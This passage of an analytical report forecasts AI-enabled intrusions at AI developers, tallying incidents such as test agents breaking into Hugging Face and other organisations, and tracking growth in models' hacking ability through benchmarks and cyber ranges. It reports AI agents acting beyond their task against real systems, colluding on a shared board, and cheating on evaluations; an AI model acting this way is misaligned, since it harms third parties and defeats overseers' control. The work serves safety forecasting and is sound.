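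A month later, Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools, used AI agents to try to break into Anthropic's systems under Anthropic's own bug-hunting programme. Former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, founded the company. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese article based on the *Washington Post*'s reporting, gives both companies' accounts. Cathedral says that its agents got in within 12 hours through flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. They reached meeting notes, pay and job-offer details, and staff chats about advanced models.

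Anthropic confirms that Cathedral got into limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. These held some business contacts and basic user account records, but Anthropic says Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or the models. It also says its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. By its account, Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, which the 12 hours would not include.

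The two companies also disagree about whether this was a proper test. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking some of the programme's rules, failing to disclose everything it did and exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the *Post*'s invitation. He judged that the researchers had found a serious problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His view supports the finding but doesn't settle whether Cathedral broke the rules. This list classes the intrusion as a security test with disputed authorisation, and totals should be given with and without it.

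### The agent that Perplexity blocked

The attack on Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, began in late October. The company noticed it on 2 November, when newly registered accounts started probing its systems (ThreatRoundup, *One Prompt, 276 Tasks*, 2026). An autonomous agent kept trying to get in for about two weeks. At its busiest, it sent 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, or about 60 a second (Abdullahi, *Perplexity Fends Off AI-Driven Attack With 48,000 Requests in 13 Minutes*, 2026). It was looking for credentials that would give access to two of the best AI models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. Perplexity, which published the case on 2 December, says it blocked everything.

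The attacker had left their own server exposed to the internet, and its contents showed that the agent had already broken into two other companies. *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the agent stole secrets from both but never got the Bedrock access it was after. This was one operation with three known targets and two successes. If the attacker had secured the server, the public record would contain only the failed attempt. The two other companies haven't been publicly named, and renting models through Bedrock wouldn't make them AI developers, so they aren't counted as AI developers for now.

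### Three types and their counts

The cases fall into three types: accidents by a developer's own models, security tests and hostile attacks. The table also includes the intrusions at organisations outside the class because they involve the same models or the same attacker. All dates are in 2026.

| Date | Victim | Type | Degree of autonomy | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face (and OpenAI's own systems, June–July) | Accident | On its own | Agents took private code, credentials and data | OpenAI |
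| January; April onwards | Organisations not known to be AI developers (four cases) | Accident | On its own | Models gained access in all four | Anthropic |
| September (published) | OpenAI | Security test | Assisted or semi-autonomous | Researchers reached private code | CBS News |
| October (published) | Anthropic | Security test, rules in dispute | Semi-autonomous | Agents reached business data | 凤凰网 |
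| October–November | Perplexity | Hostile | On its own | Perplexity blocked the agent | ThreatRoundup |
| By early December | Two unnamed companies (same operation) | Hostile | On its own | Agent stole secrets | Markovic |

Some of the autonomy labels are judgment calls. Cathedral's intrusion is labeled semi-autonomous because, by Anthropic's account, the researchers chose to switch from Cathedral's own software to its suppliers'. The Hugging Face label is better supported, since the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) also found that no human directed the attack.

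Counting only operations that targeted AI developers gives these totals:

| Type | Operations | Succeeded | In the main count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Security test | 2 | 2 | No, unless Cathedral went outside the test |
| Hostile attack | 1 | 0 | Yes |

The minimum definition leaves out authorised tests, so the main count is two, or three with Cathedral. The main count is a better basis for a forecast than the total of four. No hostile AI-enabled intrusion at an AI developer is yet known to have succeeded.

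**Accidents** depend on how many hacking tests developers run, how well they isolate them, and how likely the models are to keep going when they should stop. All of these can change quickly, in either direction. The same evaluation partner built the environments for all four Anthropic cases, so a single correction could prevent a whole group of future accidents. OpenAI shut down ExploitGym and the research model. Anthropic first blamed its cases mostly on faulty operations, but later concluded that the models had also explained away evidence that their targets were real, and had acted recklessly. This behavior varies by model. When Anthropic recreated one of the situations in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. More capable models could therefore cause fewer accidents per test. But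 they may also be better at escaping environments that held earlier models, and developers may run many more tests.

Accidents also come in clusters. Agents share what they find, as they did at OpenAI, or several runs make the same mistake, as they did at Anthropic. There could easily be none for a year and then five in a month.

The number of **security tests** depends on rewards, rules and publicity. A developer that doubles its payments for bugs, or opens more of its systems to bug hunters, will probably see more intrusions without being any less safe. People familiar with Cathedral's plans told the *Post* that it wanted to draw attention to the security problems of leading AI developers, and it also sells security tools. Such publicity can attract imitators for a few months, until such break-ins are no longer news. Although the tests are poor evidence of how often criminals attack, they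 are good evidence of what would happen if they did. Hacktron got in with a model made by OpenAI's competitor, and a thief with the same tools might have managed it too.

**Hostile attacks** depend on what AI developers have that is worth stealing and how much an attempt costs. Perplexity's attacker wanted access to models, which would let someone use them at another company's expense and perhaps anonymously. Such access becomes more valuable as the top models get better and more restricted, and cheap agents reduce the cost of each attempt. Neither factor has much to do with how developers isolate their tests, so a fix that ended accidents would not change the rate of hostile attacks. The rate calculation therefore has to treat each type of intrusion separately and add them only at the end, if at all.

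### Which companies are in the class

Suppliers are the hardest companies to classify. WorkOS, for example, sells sign-in software to other businesses, including AI developers. A break-in there could give an attacker access to several developers at once, but WorkOS neither builds nor hosts AI models. If the class included WorkOS, it would also have to include the companies that handle developers' payrolls, analytics and customer records, and it would soon resemble the software industry as a whole. The class should therefore exclude suppliers. An operation should count when the attacker goes through a supplier into a developer's own systems, as Cathedral did, and the record should name the supplier as the route. Someone who insures WorkOS needs the rate for all organisations, adjusted upward because WorkOS's customers are attractive targets.

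The list should also exclude misuse of users' accounts that doesn't reach a developer's internal systems, because otherwise every stolen chatbot password would count as an intrusion at an AI developer. This rules out an episode in May, when OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face but did not get into Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI has not linked that episode to the July attack.

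Nobody keeps an official register of AI developers. A narrow list of those that train leading general-purpose models has about a dozen names: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. This list leaves out two of the four targets, Hugging Face and Perplexity. Adding platforms that host models and smaller companies that train their own brings the total to perhaps 50, a working estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The share of developers targeted is 8 percent on the broad list (four of 50) and 17 percent on the narrow one (two of 12).

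Forecasters should list the AI developers they will count before checking which ones were attacked. Otherwise they may add Perplexity because it was in the news and leave out twenty similar companies with no reported attacks that year, which would make attacks look more common than they are.

### Ordinary breaches for comparison

Intruders were breaking into AI developers before AI could do much of the work of an intrusion. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read staff discussions about the company's technology. In May 2024 Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for running AI applications, and suspected that the intruder had obtained some users' secret keys. SecurityWeek reported another case, in which attackers compromised two OpenAI employees' devices and stole credentials from the company's code repositories.

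Suppliers were also a weak point. OpenAI ended its ties with the analytics company Mixpanel after a breach there affected developers, according to a headline in ITPro's *OpenAI to pay up to $20k in rewards*. In 2026, outsiders gained access to Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos model by guessing its online location. They had learned how Anthropic named its models from data stolen from Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI, Tom's Hardware reported. Under the rule for suppliers, the Mixpanel breach is excluded from the class, and the access to Mythos counts as an ordinary breach at Anthropic.

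Intruders in both groups got much the same things: staff messages, credentials, code and access to models. None of these accounts describes the theft of a leading model's parameters. Because of this similarity, ordinary breaches are a useful second reference class for hostile attacks, although the list is short. It has two dated cases before 2026, or less than one a year across the whole class, and a thorough search would find more. Ordinary breaches don't help forecast accidents, because no model before 2026 is known to have broken into another company during a test.

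### Why disclosure rules affect the count

OpenAI told its employees about the 2023 breach that April, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, from the *New York Times*. The company had decided not to announce it because the hacker took no information about customers or partners. Breach laws mostly cover personal data, so companies may not have to report stolen code or staff chats. Some of the apparent rise in 2026 may therefore come from companies disclosing intrusions more often.

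Public knowledge of accidents depends even more on openness, because the developer may be the only one who knows about them. Anthropic's four cases would probably have stayed unknown without its own review, which it began because OpenAI had published. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* noted that such cases raise questions about disclosure standards and liability. A developer that fears lawsuits has a reason to look less hard for accidents. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents, but it also acknowledged that its findings could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had influenced some of its decisions in drafting the report.

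A rule that made every developer report accidents and code theft would raise the count in its first year even if nothing else changed. Reviews of old transcripts would raise it further by uncovering older cases, as Anthropic's search in August uncovered a break-in from January. A forecaster should note when any such rule takes effect and assign each case to the year of the attack.

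## Measure how fast offensive capability is growing

The attacks counted so far used models from 2025 and 2026. Attackers in 2027 will have better ones, so a forecast needs to account for how fast models' hacking ability is growing. Most benchmark scores can't be used to measure this growth rate, because they stop at 100 percent and a rise from 40 to 60 percent can reflect different gains in ability on different benchmarks. A better measure is the cyber time horizon, which is the length of the hacking tasks a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. It can keep growing as long as testers have hard enough tasks.

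### How AISI builds a time horizon

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most useful estimate for this purpose, because it tests hacking specifically and gives every model the same budget. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the method:

1. AISI assembles tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system, for example a web application or a program whose source code the model can't see.
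2. It gives each task a length, which is the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours.
3. It runs each model with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. (Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.)
4. It works out how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. This length is the model's time horizon.
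5. It takes the most capable model at each date and fits an exponential curve to the horizons, which gives a doubling time.

Suppose a model solves nearly all five-minute tasks, 80 percent of 16-minute tasks and a third of two-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80 percent success is 16 minutes, which is AISI's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 16 minutes is how long the tasks take a human, and the model may be faster or slower. The figure applies only to tasks like those in AISI's suite.

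Errors in the expert times distort the growth rate only if the proportional error changes with task length. If AISI had overestimated every task's length by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The evidence is weakest for long tasks, because only six take eight hours or more and AISI has few human times for them.

The token cap keeps results comparable from year to year, but it makes models look less capable than they are. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the cap, in its tests on simulated networks, and thinks performance would probably still improve with more. Recent models gain the most from a larger budget, so the cap probably also hides some of the growth. In a later study, AISI found that raising such caps changes how fast the best models appear to improve. But AISI can't simply remove the cap,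 because the newest models would then succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

### Doubling times

The horizon after t months is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d),

where H0 is the horizon at the start and d is the doubling time in months. In November 2025 AISI estimated d at 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. (These work through a problem in writing before they answer.) With d = 4.7, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/4.7), or about 5.9, in a year.

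Other researchers have made similar estimates. Peters (2025) applied METR's time-horizon method to five hacking benchmarks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested ten professional security experts to measure how long tasks take humans, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. METR's own time horizons cover software engineering, which overlaps with hacking. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) cites METR's earlier doubling time of 7 months, and AISI calculated the newer doubling time from METR's results.

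| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, Peters, June 2025 | about 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Hacking, AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Hacking since late 2024, AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Hacking since 2019, Lyptus Research | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Hacking since 2024, Lyptus Research | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Software since 2019, METR | 7 months | 3.3 times |
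| Software since late 2024, METR's results | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Much of the spread in estimated doubling times comes from the choice of starting date. Lyptus Research estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months when its trend began in 2019 and 5.7 months when it began in 2024. A forecast for the next year should use the recent period because attackers now have reasoning models.

Leaving out any single model moves AISI's estimate of 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no one model created the trend. A forecast needs a wider range than this, because the estimate could also be off due to unrepresentative tasks, errors in the expert completion times or a change of pace. METR's similar estimate of 4.2 months is reassuring, but the two organisations tested many of the same models in much the same way and could share some errors.

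The starting horizon and the doubling time should come from the same source. Peters put the horizon of the best models of June 2025 at 6 minutes, with a 50 percent success rate. At the same success rate, Lyptus Research put the horizon of two models from February 2026 at about three hours. Calculating growth from these two figures gives a doubling time of seven weeks, far shorter than either study found. The likely reason is that Peters gave each model a single attempt, while Lyptus Research allowed two million tokens.

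### The break in spring 2026

AISI's 4.7 months predates Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, about six months after Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the February trend, a model six months after Sonnet 4.5 would have reached

16 × 2^(6/4.7) ≈ 39 minutes.

Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt and within AISI's token cap. At the old pace, getting from 16-minute tasks to eight-hour tasks would have taken about 23 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth too once AISI lifted the cap.

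This comparison is crude, because AISI's fitted curve may not pass exactly through Sonnet 4.5 and six tasks are a small sample. But eight hours is about twelve times as long as 39 minutes, and these errors are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Mythos Preview's actual horizon is unknown because AISI lacked tasks hard enough to find the length at which the model starts to fail, and it doesn't appear to have published a newer cyber horizon.

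Simple arithmetic may explain part of the jump. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a model of a task with n independent steps, in which an AI makes a fatal error at each step with probability ε. To finish the whole task with probability q, it needs (1 − ε)^n = q, which gives

n ≈ ln(1/q) / ε.

An agent that makes an error on 1 percent of steps can complete a task of about 22 steps with an 80 percent chance of success. If it makes an error on only 0.1 percent of steps, it can complete about 223, so its horizon grows tenfold. If the error rate falls steadily as developers use more computing power, the horizon grows exponentially, and if a new model avoids one common kind of mistake, the horizon can jump. Real errors are not independent, and a good agent can notice a mistake and go back, so this calculation is an illustration and not a way to predict jumps.

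*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, gives a second estimate of the break. It combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, so that harder tests can separate models that get nearly full marks on the easier ones. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The 7-month figure is a safer estimate of the size of the break than anything calculated from AISI's six long tasks.

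A break like this makes the next year much harder to extrapolate. Taking a 4.7-month doubling time and a jump of 7 months, the growth from April 2026 to April 2027 could follow several paths:

- Mythos Preview arrived early, and later models fall back to the old line. The year then brings only five months' worth of progress, or 2.1 times.
- The jump was a one-off, and growth continues at the old pace from the higher level. The horizon grows 5.9 times.
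- The pace itself has increased. Models made about 21 months' worth of progress in the 14 months or so from early 2025, which would shorten the doubling time to about 3.1 months. The horizon grows about 15 times.

Drawing a trend line through Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview alone would be a mistake, because it would imply thirtyfold growth every six months, or 900-fold in a year.

Results since April are evidence against a return to the earlier trend, because OpenAI's autumn models passed tests that its July model failed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upward this year and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing. Growth could still slow if computing power grows more slowly. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the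 growth rate of the time horizon, so a 4.7-month doubling time would become 9.4 months. The model assumes that AI will not rapidly speed up its own progress by improving AI software, which the paper acknowledges is contestable.

### Tests of building exploits

Anthropic later explained that when it released Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure the model. Two harder benchmarks appeared within weeks of the release.

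*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) turns 898 real software flaws into tasks. OpenAI's agents were working on this benchmark when they broke into Hugging Face. In each task, an agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to capture a hidden flag by running code it isn't authorised to run. A second AI reads the attempt to check that the agent used the intended flaw and not an easier one. The main results come from tests with standard defences turned off. With defences on, agents succeeded substantially less often but still completed some tasks.

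| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | Browser engine (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All tasks (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 |

Mythos Preview led overall, but GPT-5.5 solved nearly twice as many tasks in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Forecasters interested in one kind of target should look at the score for that kind.

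A perfect score is impossible, because some of the flaws can only crash a program. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70 percent of the tasks are solvable with defences off. Taking the midpoint, about 584 tasks, Mythos Preview solved 27 percent of what was possible instead of 17 percent. abstatisticalconsulting, in *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, gives the same 60 to 70 percent, but this isn't independent support, since the writer worked on Epoch AI's analysis. (The post also gives the number of tasks as 869, where the paper has 898.)

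The ceiling on ExploitGym scores matters more now that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has scored 42.4 percent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. If the most any model can score is 60 to 70 percent, GPT-6 Astra is already three-fifths to seven-tenths of the way there. Its score is comparable with GPT-5.5's 13 percent only if OpenAI used the same time limit and defences.

ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, can no longer measure improvement in the best models. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* explains that models get credit for partial progress in five tiers, the highest of which is running any command on the target. With occasional hints from a human, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 points out of 16 and reached the top tier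 on 21 flaws, while GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 and reached it on two, according to Developments Today's *Benchmarking a more dangerous capability frontier*. Without hints, the averages were 9.55 and 4.30. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score, Gooding noted in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI's previous model had scored 78.5 percent, according to Goryachev.

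noze reports that OpenAI then rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, and that GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 39.0 percent. The model may have seen fixes or write-ups of the older flaws in training, or the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. In both cases, the score on recent flaws is the better guide to what an attacker could do with a newly disclosed flaw. A test built on recent flaws can also stay useful for longer, because testers can keep replacing them.

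These benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a flaw that someone has already found. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough for the best models. It instead looked at how many serious flaws 21 organisations recorded. The number for May 2026 was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline, but companies were also spending far more on looking for flaws, helped by up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Scores for exploiting flaws therefore shouldn't be used as a growth rate for zero-days.

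### Attacks on simulated networks

An intruder needs more than one exploit. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI moved from isolated challenges to cyber ranges because the challenges were too simple and unrealistic and gave a poor picture of defensive monitoring.

The Last Ones is a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model starts with a foothold, and AISI planted a route for it to find. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs in AISI's first tests, and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. AISI later raised these counts to 6 and 3. Mythos Preview's improvement came from a newer version with the same name, so test records need to include the version as well as the name. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range that no model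 had solved before, in 3 of 10 runs.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 11 to 60 percent, and six with a rate of about 31 to 83 percent. The model that scored higher on The Last Ones could therefore have done so by luck, although it also ranks higher on Epoch AI's index.

Zero Energy, which has no planted attack path, was supposed to be much harder. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the NCSC. The model's goal is to take administrative control of the research part of the network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the exercise as a test of whether models can find an attack path for themselves.

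GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time, though Thesis9 reports that more time, tokens or different prompts might have helped it. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the typical effort:

| Model | Median time | Median cost |
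|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Headlines mostly used the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). A forecast should use the median time and cost, since an attacker can't choose to have only lucky runs.

A misconfigured router made the test easier than AISI intended by letting the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models still had no passwords, but they were in much the same position as an intruder who already has a foothold in the network. The result is good evidence that these models can take over a network from the inside, but weak evidence that they can break in. AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting from inside separately in the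 next version.

In Zero Energy, success went from zero to 100 percent between OpenAI's July and September models. That shows the models crossed a threshold but not how far past it they are, so it can't be used to calculate a growth rate. Cost and time can still show improvement after every run succeeds. Both fell by more than 60 percent from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, in less than three months. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but testers should keep publishing these figures, because a cheaper attack lets an attacker make more attempts.

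### What the tests leave out

The largest omission is **defenders**, because Zero Energy had automated protection but no people or AI watching for intruders and responding. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it clashed with the simulation. The machines lacked security updates from September onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through.

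Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that it matters whether tests include defenders. In the security company's own tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent at attacking simulated networks, up from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 percent at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85. At evading detection, it scored 52 percent, up from 51. Applying a single growth rate to every skill would therefore overestimate how quickly intruders get better at staying hidden. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders because networks without them may soon be too easy.

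Safeguards were off in the AISI and ExploitGym tests, so the results apply most directly to attackers who can get around them. On OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of requests for hacking help and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent, according to OpenAI. Because Astra, the newer model, is more capable but refuses more often, what an ordinary subscriber can do with the best models may have grown more slowly than benchmark scores have, or even shrunk. A persistent attacker will get help with more than 8.5 percent of his requests, because he can keep rewording the ones Astra refuses.

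**Scaffolds and effort** can change a score as much as a new model does. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes how this happened to the consultancy's ranking of models by the threat they pose. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites an experiment in which an automated search for better scaffolds contributed much of an open-weight model's performance. AISI uses a simple scaffold to measure its horizons, so a skilled attacker may already be able to exceed the published figure. A model can also score low because it stops early. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks and the older Opus 4.6 solved 15, but Opus 4.7 stopped after an average of 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6.

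A limitation in the tests that stays constant affects estimates of the level of ability much more than estimates of its growth. If every test uses the same simple scaffold and no defenders, the measured time horizons may all be wrong by a similar factor, but the doubling time can still be about right. Changing the settings between two tests distorts the growth estimate far more, because the effect of the change can be mistaken for progress.

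The shortage of hard tasks affects estimates of growth because it hides improvement beyond the hardest tasks tested. METR's software time horizons have the same problem. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's trend, leaves out models whose horizon at 50 percent success exceeds 16 hours. This avoids unreliable figures, but it removes the newest models first, so a recent acceleration would be slow to appear in the trend.

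### Which measure to use

No single measure suits every forecast.

| What the forecaster needs | Measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in general hacking ability over a year | AISI's time horizon | The 4.7 months predates Mythos Preview |
| Whether a new model is ahead of trend | Epoch AI's index | It mostly reflects exploit-building |
| How easily attackers can use newly published flaws | ExploitBench rebuilt with recent flaws, then ExploitGym | ExploitGym's real maximum is 60 to 70 percent |
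| Whether AI can take over a network on its own | Zero Energy and its successors | Nobody was defending the network |
| How many attempts an attacker can afford | Median cost of a successful run | Only two models have figures |
| Whether intrusions will become harder to detect | Irregular's evasion score | It compares only two models |

For a forecast of all AI-enabled intrusions in 2027, the time horizon should be the main measure and the others should serve as checks. The central case is a doubling time of 4.7 months. Reasonable alternatives are a slow case of 8 months, which was AISI's earlier estimate, and a fast case of 3.1 months, which treats the spring jump as a lasting change of pace. Over a year, the time horizon would grow 2.8 times in the slow case, 5.9 times in the central case and about 15 times in the fast case. The fast case deserves more weight than the slow one, given how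 the autumn models performed. These figures measure growth in the length of task that the best models can complete, and the number of attacks may grow by much less.

The forecaster should revise the central case as soon as AISI or another group publishes time horizons from a suite that includes tasks taking several days. If the autumn models' horizons on that suite are close to those expected from a 4.7-month doubling time starting at Mythos Preview, the jump was a one-off. If they are well above that, the forecaster should move to the fast case.

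## Test whether benchmarks foretold the attacks on AI developers

Benchmark results public by 10 July 2026 showed that the best models could carry out most of the steps in an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The results gave almost no information about whether a model would attempt such an attack, whether OpenAI's isolation would contain it, or when an attack would happen. Benchmarks are somewhat more useful for predicting attacks that a person intends.

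These conclusions come from a back-test, which checks a forecasting method against past events using only what people knew beforehand. The cut-off is 10 July because OpenAI's agents first got into Hugging Face on 11 July. People who call the attack foreseeable may mean any of four things:

1. **Ability:** models were able to do this.
2. **Choice:** a model would choose to do it without anyone asking.
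3. **Isolation:** the barriers around the test would fail.
4. **Timing:** it would happen within a stated period, such as three months.

The attack needed the first three to be true at once, and a useful forecast needs the fourth as well.

### The case that the ability was already known

On 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, Alexander Barry argued in Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the models' ability to carry it out was no surprise. The attack required at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems. Barry pointed out that several independent groups had already measured the skills involved: finding flaws in real software, building exploits for them and combining those exploits to take over a network. He cited ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges, two benchmarks from Irregular and Epoch AI's own index.

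Barry conceded that the exact details would have been hard to predict. He also set aside the model's decision to attack, which he considered a very important part of the incident. His argument therefore covers only the first claim.

Some of his evidence was very recent, so a back-test has to check when each item became public. He quoted Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which reports that the model found new zero-days in widely used software. He also mentioned a case from AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, in which a model given an impossible task tried to get into AISI's test infrastructure.

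| Evidence | Public | Allowed in the back-test? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 well above the trend | May | Yes |
| ExploitGym and ExploitBench scores for the same two models | By June | Yes |
| Epoch AI: Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend | June | Yes |
| Irregular: GPT-5.6 Sol's zero-days | By 22 July | Doubtful |
| AISI's range results for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | By 22 July | Doubtful |
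| AISI: the impossible task | 21 July | No |

Barry's argument holds without the last three rows. By May, Mythos Preview had completed AISI's attack on a simulated company network, and that test alone covers much of what the agents later did inside Hugging Face. But the sources are less independent than they look, because Epoch AI built its index from other groups' benchmarks. Irregular reports that GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws in Irregular's evaluation, so the ability existed a generation earlier, whether or not outsiders could have known about it by 10 July.

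A bigger weakness is that the research model behind most of the attack had no public scores. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, drew a general lesson from this in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. He said public release is no longer the important barrier to harm, since a model can do damage during training or internal tests.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a fairer test of Barry's argument, because outsiders had evaluated it. According to OpenAI, one GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face production server after repeating a method that another agent had worked out. Its attempts to get wider access from there failed. This is evidence that a publicly tested model could do important parts of the attack, but it doesn't show that the model could have done all of it alone.

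Success rates against real, defended systems were also low. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that uses real phones, databases and networks with their normal defences and no planted flaws. Models solved few of its challenges. But a low success rate is less reassuring when agents can try many times. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

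1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent.

Most of the agents' actions against Hugging Face failed too.

### What the benchmarks left out

**Propensity** doesn't follow from ability. In AISI's hacking tests, every model it checked for cheating sometimes tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 percent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and thinks how developers train a model matters a great deal.

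Two models of similar ability can behave quite differently. In late July, AISI discovered that agents had acted against real people and organisations during a hacking challenge that it had run 122 times. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Claude Mythos 5 took 15 of the 17 unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Barry lists both as able to take over a simulated company network consistently. (The comparison is rough, because a model that makes more runs has more chances to misbehave.)

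The same model can also behave differently in different set-ups. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In early experiments, this tendency fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's commercial products. A forecaster who knew only the model's hacking score could not have told these set-ups apart.

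Measuring a model's maximum ability may even make an accident more likely. Developers turn off safeguards, set very hard tasks and let agents work for a long time. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the improvised message board when they had longer to reason. It also found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task:

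(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

Nothing in the benchmark's instructions suggested that agents would attack anyone else. Barry quotes the standard prompt in his newsletter, abstatisticalconsulting. Under that prompt, an exploit counts only if it relies on the flaw named in the task. Unless OpenAI had changed the prompt substantially, agents that broke into other systems were going beyond their instructions.

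Even a tiny propensity matters when there are many runs. Anthropic later found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 test runs. If runs were independent, 20,000 of them at that rate would produce at least one break-in with a probability of

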